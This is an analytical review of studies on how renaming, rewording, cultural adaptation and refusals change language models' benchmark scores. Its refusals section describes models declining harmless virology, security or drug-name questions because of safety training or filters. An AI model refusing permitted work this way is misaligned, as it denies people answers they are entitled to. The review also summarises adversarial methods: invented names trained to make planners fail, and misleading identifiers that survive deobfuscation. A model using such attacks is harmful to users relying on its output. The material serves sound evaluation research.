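Researchers disagreed about whether a new version of a letter puzzle required an extra skill. In the original version, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". GPT models had done well on such analogies, which some researchers took as a sign of general analogical reasoning. Critics then gave the models a shuffled alphabet and asked for the same kind of change within its order. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse, and the critics concluded that the earlier success had depended on similar material in the training data.

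Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attribute the errors to difficulty with counting instead. To find the letter two places ahead in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to locate a letter's position in a list. GPT-4 did this poorly even without an analogy to solve, correctly identifying the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time.

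They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to convert letters into positions and was about as accurate as the human participants. When they told it not to run code, it got 22.5% right, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%. The improvement therefore came from running code, not from some other difference between the two versions.

This is good evidence that the low scores didn't measure analogical reasoning alone. It doesn't fully establish the counting explanation, because converting letters into positions also makes the content familiar. A strange sequence of letters becomes something like "1 2 3 4", which models have seen many times. Webb and colleagues accept this, but reply that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 wrote the conversion code without being told to. A further test could use the ordinary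 alphabet with steps of seven letters, which would keep the content familiar but make the counting hard.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Comparing a published question with a renamed version does not separate the three explanations. That requires new items and a way to remove the extra work. The scores in this table are invented.

| Comparison | Example scores | What the difference reflects |
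|---|---|---|
| Published items and new items with similar content and difficulty | 95% and 88% | Memorization of the published items |
| New items with familiar content and the same items with unfamiliar content | 88% and 70% | Familiar content and extra work together |
| The same two versions, with software doing the extra work in both | 90% and 84% | Mostly familiar content |

Here memorization would account for 7 points. Familiar content would account for about 6 points of the 18-point gap, and the extra work for the remaining 12. This split is approximate, because help with the extra work may raise scores more when the content is also unfamiliar.

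The new planning tasks from Corrêa and colleagues provide the second comparison. The third is harder to arrange, as an experiment by Obadinma and Zhu (2026) illustrates. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, they trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names. With the same three kinds of names, o4-mini solved 92%, 44% and 40%.

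Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out an ordinary meaning for each invented name before planning. In a simple navigation task, it recovered most of the meanings and planned well with the translated version. They suggest that models struggle to interpret names and plan at the same time. However, the translation also restored familiar words, whose everyday associations would explain the result equally well. Translating the names into short, neutral labels would be a better test, because the model would have less to interpret but no such associations to rely on.

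### How probable the text is

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Embers of autoregression* that accuracy would depend on how common a task is and how probable its input and correct output are as text, even when the task has one definite answer.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the best output is the one that maximizes

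P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well a candidate output fits the input, and the second is how probable that output is as text. Only one output fits when decoding a cipher, so the second factor wouldn't matter if the model estimated fit perfectly. Suppose the correct word is "chanted", with an estimated fit of 0.9, and the model gives "changed" a fit of 0.02 instead of zero. If "changed" is 100 times as probable in that sentence, the products of the two factors are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, and the model will choose the wrong word. GPT-4 made this substitution in one of the tests.

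In 2024, GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. It decoded at least half of the messages whose letters had been shifted 1, 3 or 13 places along the alphabet, the most common shifts in such ciphers, but fewer than 3% of those with any other shift. The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks, except for recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out and must have seen.

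Later that year, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. o1 was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task was, but its performance still depended on that and on the probability of the output.

This account may help explain why new subject matter lowers scores more in some tests than in others. A word problem has the same numerical answer whether it is about melons or pencils, so the new subject mainly affects the input. A plan for a renamed domain, however, has to contain the strange names, which makes the correct output improbable. Scores do tend to drop more in planning tests, but the two kinds of test differ in many other ways that could also explain this.

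The account also fits QwQ's poor results with words like "plant" and "harvest", if the words' ordinary associations made a wrong action more probable than the right one. But such an explanation is easy to come up with after seeing the results. Researchers could test it by measuring the probabilities of right and wrong actions under each set of names, then using them to predict which names will cause the most failures.

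## Studies in medicine, programming and sensitive topics

Medical questions, computer programs and political data are closer to what people use language models for than syllogisms or renamed blocks. They are harder to use as evidence of content effects, because the name of a drug or variable can carry information that a doctor or programmer would rightly use, and because a model may decline to answer a question it could have answered correctly.

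### Brand and generic drug names

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions from the MedQA and MedMCQA datasets. Two physicians removed questions in which the new name made no sense, such as those that used the brand name of a skin cream for a drug given intravenously. Because both names refer to the same drug, as ibuprofen and Advil do, the swap strictly changes a question's wording and not its content, though the two names can have very different associations.

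Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models, and the average change was a drop of 3.9 percentage points. Llama 3 70B, for example, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. The results for commercial models look less reliable, since GPT-3.5 scored 97% and beat both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The 16 open-weight models fell by 4.9 points on average.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized exam questions. They searched Dolma, a public training dataset, for eight-token sequences from each question and found matches for 99% of MedQA test questions and 34% of MedMCQA ones. With the new names, scores fell by an average of only 2.4 points on MedQA, compared with 5.4 on MedMCQA. The researchers think the models recognized the MedQA questions despite the changes. However, a model trained only on Dolma scored just 31% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%, so it can't have memorized many of the answers. Exam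 questions also share stock phrases about patients, so an eight-token match doesn't prove that the whole question was in the data.

The evidence for memorization is stronger for models that other developers had further trained to do well on medical tests. One such version of Llama 3 8B fell from 85% to 70% after the swap, while the original model fell from 60% to 53%. On the log-odds scale, the first drop is about three times as large as the second.

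A simpler explanation for part of the drop in the other models could be that brand names are rarer. The median generic name appears about 137,000 times in Dolma, and the median brand name about 700 times. The larger models matched brand names to generic ones more than 97% of the time in a multiple-choice quiz, but picking the right match from a list is easier than recalling it while solving a clinical problem.

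The other explanation is that generic names contain clues. Drugs with names ending in "-cillin" are antibiotics related to penicillin, and the World Health Organization standardizes many such endings. Replacing the name therefore removes information, even though the drug is the same.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much models rely on these endings. They changed the beginning of each drug name, the ending, or both, and asked models to choose the right definition. "Ampicillin" could become "dimicillin", which doesn't exist, or "dimiglimto", which doesn't even sound like an antibiotic. Their affix score is

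(p_ending − p_neither) / (p_real − p_neither)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct definition, for a name with only the real ending, for a name with neither part real, and for the real name. If these were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the score would be 0.75, so the ending alone would produce three-quarters of the effect of the full name.

The table shows how OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, did on 653 real drugs.

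| What the model's answers depended on | Drugs | Correct definition most probable |
|---|---|---|
| The whole name | 115 | 88.2% |
| Mainly the ending | 120 | 86.6% |
| Mainly the beginning | 11 | 71.8% |
| A mixture | 23 | 82.6% |
| No reliable difference from an invented word | 384 | 23.8% |

The model did almost as well when it relied on the ending as when it relied on the whole name. A multiple-choice score therefore can't show whether a model knows a particular drug or has only worked out its class. The ending is a legitimate clue in a question about drug class, and a pharmacist might use it too. Relying on it becomes a problem when drugs with the same ending differ in the property that matters, and Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes confuse such drugs.

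The last row is evidence of missing knowledge, since the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A similar result in the study's second task has to be interpreted differently. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by the institute that develops OLMo, reports little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs, depending on the task. The lower figure comes from the second task, which asked whether a drug treats a condition and measured whether the model accepted the drug as real. A model that accepts every name as real would also show no difference between real and invented names. Meditron, a model with extra medical training, showed no reliable difference for 474 drugs on this task but accepted 91% of them as real.

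The kind of drug name used also varies with the audience. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports that, among answers naming the antidepressant sertraline, 35% of those to people asking for themselves used the brand name Zoloft, compared with 17% of those to clinicians. These figures describe the models' wording, not the patients', but they suggest that exam questions with only generic names poorly represent ordinary conversations about medicine.

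### Programs with different names

Renaming a variable from "price" to "x" or "giraffe" does not change what a program does, as long as every use of the name changes too. The names should therefore not affect how well a model predicts the program's output.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Names Disappear* by renaming the variables, functions and other named parts of programs in four ways. Neutral names, such as "var1", identify only a part's role. Lookalike names are strings of easily confused characters, such as repeated ones and letter l's. The third scheme used terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine, and the fourth used misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers. The table shows accuracy on programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems.

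| Model | Original | Neutral | Lookalike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Lookalike names lowered accuracy by 14 points on average, and misleading names by only 3. If models mainly relied on what names mean, misleading names should have lowered accuracy more. The larger drop more likely occurred because models mix up names that look alike, as a person would. The original variable names in these programs also had a median length of about two characters, so replacing most of them removed little meaning, although some function names did describe the task.

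The paper describes 96 LiveCodeBench programs and five runs on each. But every score in the table is a multiple of 1/147, truncated to one decimal place, so the results probably come from 147 test cases. By that count, GPT-4o got 21 fewer cases right with lookalike names and one fewer with misleading names. On a second benchmark, ClassEval, the researchers tested only 37 programs, and the ranking of the four schemes varied from model to model.

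Le and colleagues argue that familiar names help models retrieve memorized outputs. To test this, they gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike names and 2 times with misleading ones. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3.

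This is good evidence that some memorization occurs and that names can trigger it, but memorization doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy. Misleading names suppressed the old outputs the most but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than one point. Lookalike names suppressed the old outputs less and lowered accuracy by 14 points.

Names had a much larger effect when the task was to summarize a program's purpose. On ClassEval, GPT-4o's score for summarizing whole programs fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 after renaming. With the original names, it identified one program as the game Minesweeper, but after renaming it only gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. Names are part of the evidence about what a program is for, and a human reader would lose that evidence too, so this isn't strictly a content effect.

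Misleading names can also do more damage on other tasks. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work in which they hurt code analysis more than random strings did, though with a much older family of models. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when reconstructing readable code from deliberately obscured code. A model could therefore predict a program's output correctly and still describe the program badly.

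### Word problems in other cultural settings

In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) adapted 1,198 GSM8K word problems to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They used templates to replace names, foods, currencies and other cultural details, but kept the numbers and the surrounding English text. Fourteen models answered each question three times and got credit only if all three answers were right.

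Every model did worse on all six versions than on the original. The average drop ranged from 1.8 points on the Haiti version to 2.5 on the Somalia version. The abstract gives a maximum drop of 5.9 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, but the detailed results include a drop of 6.3 points for Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never lost more than 1.1 points.

These drops don't show that the cultural setting was responsible, because the models may have memorized the original questions. Singh and colleagues found that even plain paraphrases of GSM8K questions lowered scores by 1.2 points. A fairer control would replace Lisa and Peter with other common American names, and chocolate bars with another American snack. The six versions are equally new, so differences between them can't come from recognizing the originals. However, the averages for Haiti and Somalia differ by only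 0.7 points.

Some replacements also damaged the questions. In one published example, two people sell "Sai bhaji" door to door, and the model must work out how many are in a box. Sai bhaji is a dish of spinach and lentils, so the question would sound at least as strange in Pakistan as anywhere else. In other questions, "jija" replaced "wife", although a jija is a sister's husband. A model that has learned the word's correct meaning could easily misinterpret how the people in the question are related.

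Karim and colleagues sorted 18,887 errors by type and found that only 8.5% involved family relationships, currencies or units. They concluded that cultural changes affect reasoning more broadly. But the total includes errors on the original questions, and many errors on the adapted questions that would have happened without the changes. The average drops in score imply only about 2,230 extra errors across all models and countries. The 1,597 errors involving relationships, currencies and units could therefore account for as much as 70% of the extra ones. Some of those 1,597 must have occurred on the original questions, and separate counts for the two versions would show how many.

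The researchers also suggest that familiarity with a culture can help, because Mistral Saba, a model trained on material from the Middle East and South Asia, lost only 0.25 points, or three questions, on the Pakistani version. But Saba's results are a better sign of general robustness than of regional knowledge, because it lost only four questions on the Haitian version, and Haiti is in neither region.

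### The same numbers about skin cream and gun control

When content is political, a reader may prefer one answer for reasons unrelated to the numbers. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment by Kahan and colleagues that isolates this influence in people. Participants saw data from a fictional study on either the effectiveness of a skin cream or the effect of a gun control measure on crime.

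Suppose the table looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 |
| Did not use it | 90 | 20 |

People who used the cream did worse than those who didn't, since only 71% of users improved, compared with 82% of the others. The cream can still seem to work, because far more users improved than got worse. The same four numbers could describe cities with and without a gun control measure, where crime either fell or rose. A supporter of gun control may then be tempted to accept the first impression that the measure works, while an opponent may be keener to calculate the percentages.

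A complete test also needs versions with the column headings swapped, so that the data favor the cream or the gun control measure. With only one version, a model whose answer is always that gun control works would look either biased or perfectly accurate, depending on the table used. The design resembles the syllogism experiments, with the added advantage that an evaluator can check the answer by division.

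Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four other political studies. These materials use statements to encourage people either to side with their party or to be accurate, then ask for opinions on subjects such as energy policy and tax cuts, and for ratings of arguments. The models' average opinions usually didn't change the way people's had. Of 22 correlations between models and people, only three were positive and statistically significant.

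This result is only weak evidence that political content has no effect on models. The statements influence people partly by reminding them which party they belong to, and the researchers had not assigned the models a party. Opinions also have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a political topic would make a model misread a table.

Pate and colleagues also dropped a model from a study if more than 10% of its expected answers were missing in any condition. This removed 18 of the 40 possible comparisons, including all four for Claude Haiku 4.5. The remaining results therefore cover only the models that most often gave a political opinion.

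### Refusals

Refusals can create a large content effect on tests that do have correct answers. A model may decline a harmless question about viruses or computer security because safety training has made it cautious about the subject, or a separate filter may block the question or the answer. If the scoring rule counts refusals as errors, then

score = (1 − r) × a

where r is the share of questions that the model refuses and a is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both chemistry and virology when it tries, but refuses a quarter of the virology questions. It will score 80% in chemistry and 60% in virology, although the 20-point gap comes entirely from refusals.

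Leaving out the refused questions would bring the virology score back to 80%, but this correction is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on them. If the refused questions were the hardest, the corrected score is too high. The scores alone show only that the model's accuracy on the full test would have been between 60%, if it had got all the refused questions wrong, and 85%, if it had got them all right. An evaluator could narrow this range by running the test again without the filter, or by asking for the same calculation about a less sensitive subject, such as diluting a sugar solution instead of a bacterial culture.

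Safety filters on Google's API left Gallifant and colleagues without Gemini scores for their quiz on matching brand and generic drug names. Matching Advil to ibuprofen poses little danger, so the missing scores don't show that Gemini lacked the knowledge.

Some official evaluations report restrictions separately from ability. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, and reported this separately from the model's scores on knowledge, programming and security tests. Censoring political answers is different from refusing a biology question, but the same reporting method would work for both.

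### Removing knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A lower score on sensitive content can also reflect a real difference in ability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of its training but kept general programming tasks. The company tested whether the model could exploit known flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to run code of its own choosing, given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material included (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

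The intervention changed what the model could learn, whereas a filter only changes which answers reach the user. The lower score is a valid result for a hacking test, but the same gap would distort the results of a general programming test.

However, the size of the loss is uncertain. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores on this test, 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro solved 19 and 17, and a difference of two could easily be due to chance. K3 would have solved seven, so the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much too large to be due to chance.

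Refusals could also have contributed to the difference. In a separate evaluation, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, so its low scores there probably weren't due to refusals. The same may be true of K3.1 Pro, but confirming this would require counting refusals for both versions.

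## Rewording without a change of meaning as a comparison

When a model's score drops after a content substitution, the new subject may be harder for it, or almost any change to the text might have lowered the score. Experimenters can separate these explanations by adding a condition that only rewords the questions. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when they replace the cities in the questions with chemicals. If rewording the questions about cities also gives 80%, the drop is poor evidence of a content effect. If rewording gives 89%, it doesn't explain most of the drop.

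Rewording the question changed GPT-4's accuracy at counting mangoes more than replacing the fruits did. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) describes a case in which a comparison with reworded text ruled out a claim about meaning. Edits that changed a text's meaning altered a model's internal representations more than superficial edits did, which looked like an effect of meaning. But rewrites that kept the meaning also altered the representations strongly, sometimes more than the edits that changed the meaning.

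A rewording has to change the text a lot without changing what it says, and these requirements conflict. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), a study of the papers that language models cite, set numerical limits for both. On average, at most 5% of five-word sequences could remain from the original, so that a model could not recognize the text from memory. The length had to stay within 15% of the original, and a measure of the text's content had to have a correlation above 0.95 with its original value.

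Researchers can also vary the phrasing in a model's training data instead of in the test. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes two small models trained on the same English documents, except that one model's copies had been machine-translated into Spanish and back. Both models saw the same facts, apart from translation errors, so a difference in their scores on ordinary English questions should mostly reflect how familiar the phrasing is.

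### Synonyms, sentence structure and rankings

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested two kinds of rewording separately. A language model either replaced words with synonyms or kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The researchers gave 23 models the original and reworded questions from three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (written answers about clinical cases, scored out of 50).

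| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with rearranged sentences | Rank agreement with synonyms | Rank agreement with rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The rank agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that about 3 pairs switched, and 0.87 means about 16.

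Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on particular words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. However, some of the synonyms seem to have damaged the questions. In one published example, the correct answer, Abraham Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", although the instructions had said to keep specialist terms. Nobody uses the new name, so a student who knew the theory could reasonably hesitate.

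Damaged questions could also explain why larger models lost more points on MMLU. The researchers took these larger losses as a sign that larger models can be more fragile. If the synonyms reduced one question in six to guesswork, a model that had scored 86% would lose about 10 points, one at 58% would lose 5.5, and one at 26% would lose almost nothing, because its score was already near chance. Three models with those original scores actually lost 9.7, 7.0 and 0.9 points.

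An earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), found that rewording questions lowers scores but leaves rankings fairly stable. It used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on random mixtures of the versions than on the original questions. This count shows that scores tend to fall but not by how much, because with thousands of questions the mixtures all give nearly the same score, so even a tiny drop is noticeable. The models' rankings changed little, with Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark.

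Both studies found stable rankings on MMLU. Kostić and colleagues found less stable rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA, which Lunardi and colleagues didn't test. AMEGA has only 135 questions, and 17 of the 23 models scored between 32 and 40 out of 50, so small changes in score could easily reorder them. Rewording may therefore change the order of closely matched models on a short test, though it probably won't reorder very unequal models on a long one.

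On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions across the six versions. But stable answers are not necessarily a good sign either. Among the smaller models, Lunardi and colleagues found that the more consistent ones were less accurate, and they could not fully explain why. Part of the reason may be that some models always picked the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores, between 22% and 27%, as if they had done this.

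Formatting changes can alter model rankings more than rewording does. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that, with no example questions in the prompt, rank correlations were 0.87 after vocabulary changes and 0.84 after sentence structure changes, but 0.67 after a change involving quotation marks. If a content substitution also changes the layout or punctuation, the experiment needs a control for that too.

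### Matching the severity of the changes

In the experiments by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms replaced many words in a question, while rearranging it often only moved a clause. The larger drop in scores with synonyms might therefore reflect the amount of change rather than the kind. Severity matching addresses this problem by comparing only changes of similar size.

*When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compares rewording questions with paraphrases and synonyms to changing their presentation through reordering, formatting and added irrelevant text. Zhang and Guo tested ten models working as agents on questions from GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). For each kind of change, they measured how often the final answer differed from the answer to the original question, whether or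 not either answer was correct.

They measured severity by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The average was 0.48 for paraphrases and 0.08 for formatting changes. Within each cell (a combination of model, benchmark and type of agent), they sorted all the variants into ten groups by edit distance and kept equal numbers of paraphrases and formatting changes from each group. For example, if a group had 12 paraphrases and 7 formatting changes, they kept 7 of each. The remaining paraphrases and formatting changes had similar distributions of edit distance.

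After matching, rewordings changed answers 19.7 percentage points more often on average than changes in presentation did, and the gap was positive in 64 of 68 cells. The gap was 18.9 points before matching, so the amount of edited text doesn't explain it. Three other measures of severity gave similar results, but none of them fully captures how much a change matters. Replacing "gives" with "gets" alters little text but can reverse a word problem, while adding a long irrelevant sentence can leave the problem intact.

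The average of 19.7 points is also much less secure than 64 positive cells out of 68 would suggest:

- In the 48 cells without Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points. The other 20 must therefore have averaged about 40, and Qwen models had also written and judged the variants.
- A further Qwen model, which the researchers had kept out of the original analysis, showed a gap of only about one point.
- When a model from another family judged a sample of the answers, the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 cells.
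- Another table lists a positive gap in only 14 of 28 cells from the original models. That is impossible if only four of all 68 cells lacked one, unless the researchers calculated the gap differently there.

Wording plausibly has some effect on scores, but this study doesn't establish its size. The study also isn't evidence of a content effect, because a problem about pencils was still about pencils after each of the five kinds of change. Zhang and Guo call paraphrases and synonyms "meaning-bearing" because they alter the words that carry the meaning, but all five kinds were supposed to preserve the question and its answer.

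### Consistency and compounding accuracy

Evaluators sometimes count how often a model gets every version of a question right. This count depends heavily on the model's ordinary accuracy, so it does not directly measure sensitivity to wording.

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true. They presented each theorem in several equivalent forms, such as "√x ≥ 0" and "0 ≤ √x". Their semantic consistency rate is the share of theorems for which a model gets all the forms right. On 50 theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 86.0% accuracy and 50% consistency, while DeepSeek V3 had 96.4% and 82%. An early abstract of *FormInv* presented the 32-point difference in consistency as a gap that standard benchmarks can't reveal.

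A later version shows that most of the spread comes from accuracy compounding over about six paraphrases. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each version right and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is

0.90⁶ = 0.53.

With an accuracy of 96%, it is

0.96⁶ = 0.78.

A 6-point difference in accuracy thus becomes a 25-point difference in consistency. For accuracies of 86.0% and 96.4%, the same calculation gives consistencies of about 40% and 80%.

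To check this on the real data, Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among all the questions, which kept its accuracy the same but broke the connection between versions of the same theorem. After shuffling, the spread between models was 40.3 points, larger than the observed 32.0.

Errors still cluster after this adjustment. The models' consistency rates were on average about 9 points higher than in the shuffled data, so a model that got one version of a theorem wrong was more likely than chance to get another wrong. This would also happen if some theorems were harder than others, so it isn't a sign of sensitivity to wording. If wording had no effect, a model would get either every version of a theorem right or every version wrong, and its consistency rate would equal its accuracy. Haiku's consistency rate of 50% is much closer to the 40% expected from independent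 errors than to its accuracy of 86%, so wording probably affects its answers.

Thomas and Thomas also propose a conditional inconsistency rate. Among the theorems a model gets right in their original form, this is the share it gets wrong in at least one valid rewording. On the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original form, the rate was 4.7% (2 theorems) for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% (18 theorems) for Haiku. On a larger set with 84 such theorems, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. When the researchers asked each question eight times, Haiku's errors were mostly repeatable.

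This is fairly good evidence that wording affects Haiku more than DeepSeek, but the 37-point gap exaggerates the difference, because a theorem counts as inconsistent if the model gets even one of about six rewordings wrong. If errors are independent, a 99.2% chance of getting each rewording right produces an inconsistency rate of about 5%, and a 91.4% chance produces a rate of about 42%. The difference per rewording is therefore roughly 8 points. The inconsistency rate is also related to general ability. A workshop abstract of *FormInv* called the rate "largely orthogonal to accuracy" despite reporting a correlation of −0.57, and the latest version drops that description.

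Compounding can make other results look dramatic too. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording, but answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of the problems. If the model had a 93.4% chance of answering each version correctly and its errors were independent, 14 versions would be enough to produce a score of about 38%. Evaluators who report such worst-case scores should also give the number of versions and the average accuracy across them.

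### How the choice of rewordings can decide a ranking

Thomas and Thomas sorted their paraphrases into eight families, and no model did best in all of them. GPT-4o made no errors when a comparison appeared in reverse order, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.7% of these statements wrong. When a definition replaced a term, as in "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime", GPT-4o got 10.0% wrong and Sonnet got 6.0% wrong.

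In a benchmark made only of these two families, GPT-4o would lead if reversed comparisons made up more than about 19% of the statements, and Sonnet would lead otherwise. A benchmark designer could easily determine this ranking without realizing it. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports a similar problem with the software that presents questions to models, where the top model depends on a setting that evaluators rarely disclose.

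This reversal depends on very few errors. The percentages suggest only 12 reversed comparisons, so Sonnet's 16.7% was probably two errors. On the larger set of theorems, its error rate in this family was 8.3%. The early abstract of *FormInv* also went too far in claiming that some weighting of the families could produce any ranking, since no weighting can reverse the order of two models if one beats the other in every family.

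Faulty paraphrases can also change rankings. If a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. In a generated paraphrase of this theorem, a number divides the sum "exactly when" it divides each of the two, which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Thomas and Thomas checked 15 paraphrases of this kind and found that 7 were wrong.

They look for such faults automatically by flagging paraphrases that most models get wrong after getting the original right. In the mathematics benchmark MathCheck, this flagged 4 of 129 groups of questions, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models. But only one group had separated second place from third and third from fourth, and GPT-4o had answered three of the removed questions correctly. Deleting flagged questions penalizes a model that is right when most others are wrong, so somebody should read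 the questions first. A manual check of MathCheck also found four other faulty groups that the method had missed.

### Crossing rewording with content substitution

The most informative comparison changes the wording and the content separately and together. For a counting test, this two-factor design needs four conditions: cities in the original wording, cities in a new wording, chemicals in the original wording, and chemicals in the new wording. The number of entries and, as far as possible, the token counts should match throughout. A simple statistical model for the results is

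log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂S + b₃RS

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, R is 1 for the new wording and 0 for the original, and S is 1 for chemicals and 0 for cities. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of rewording the city questions, and b₂ is the effect of switching from cities to chemicals in the original wording. The interaction, b₃, is how much the new wording changes the effect of switching to chemicals.

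The interaction is the change in score from rewording the questions about chemicals minus the change from rewording the questions about cities, in percentage points. The scores in this table are invented.

| Pattern | Cities, original | Cities, reworded | Chemicals, original | Chemicals, reworded | Interaction in points | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady content effect | 80% | 75% | 60% | 55% | 0 | 0.08 |
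| Gap in only one wording | 80% | 75% | 60% | 75% | +20 | 0.98 |
| Familiar original text | 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% | +15 | 1.10 |

When the content effect is steady, models score 20 points lower on questions about chemicals than on questions about cities in either wording. Rewording lowers scores by 5 points in both categories, so it can't explain the gap.

If the gap appears in only one wording, the original question about chemicals may have been confusing. Averaging the two wordings would give a content effect of 10 points, which is wrong for both.

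Memorization of a published test would produce the last pattern. Scores are 15 points higher on the original text than on versions with changed wording, changed content, or both. An experimenter who compared cities with chemicals only in the original wording would mistake this for a content effect. The last two patterns have a large positive interaction, so a report should include all four scores and not just b₃.

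Singh and colleagues tested three of the four conditions on GSM8K: the original questions, paraphrases, and new stories with new phrasing. They did not test new stories in the original phrasing, which could be written with templates.

Interactions take a lot of data to measure. With 80 different lists in each condition and an accuracy near 50%, the interaction has a standard error of 11.2 points, twice that of a single score. Detecting a 10-point interaction 80% of the time at the 5% significance level would take almost 800 lists per condition. Using the same lists in both wordings would reduce that number, but a nonsignificant interaction in a small experiment is still weak evidence that none exists.

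A single new wording is also a sample of one, so treating it as representative of all rewordings would repeat the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter could write ten phrasings, use each for both cities and chemicals, and measure how much the gap in scores varies. If the gap averages 20 points with a standard deviation of 3 points between phrasings, it will appear in almost any wording, but with a standard deviation of 20 points, about one phrasing in six would reverse it.

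## Statistical analysis of existing item-by-item results

The experiments described so far all needed new or rewritten questions. Researchers can also look for signs of content effects in existing results if they have a table showing which models answered which items correctly. Such a table takes few resources to analyze, and some tables cover thousands of models. However, nobody controlled how the items differ, so a gap between scores on a benchmark's chemistry and law questions has many possible causes.

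This work requires more than published averages. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026) argues that a rigorous science of evaluation needs the results for each item.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' properties together from right and wrong answers. The simplest version gives each language model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is

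P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

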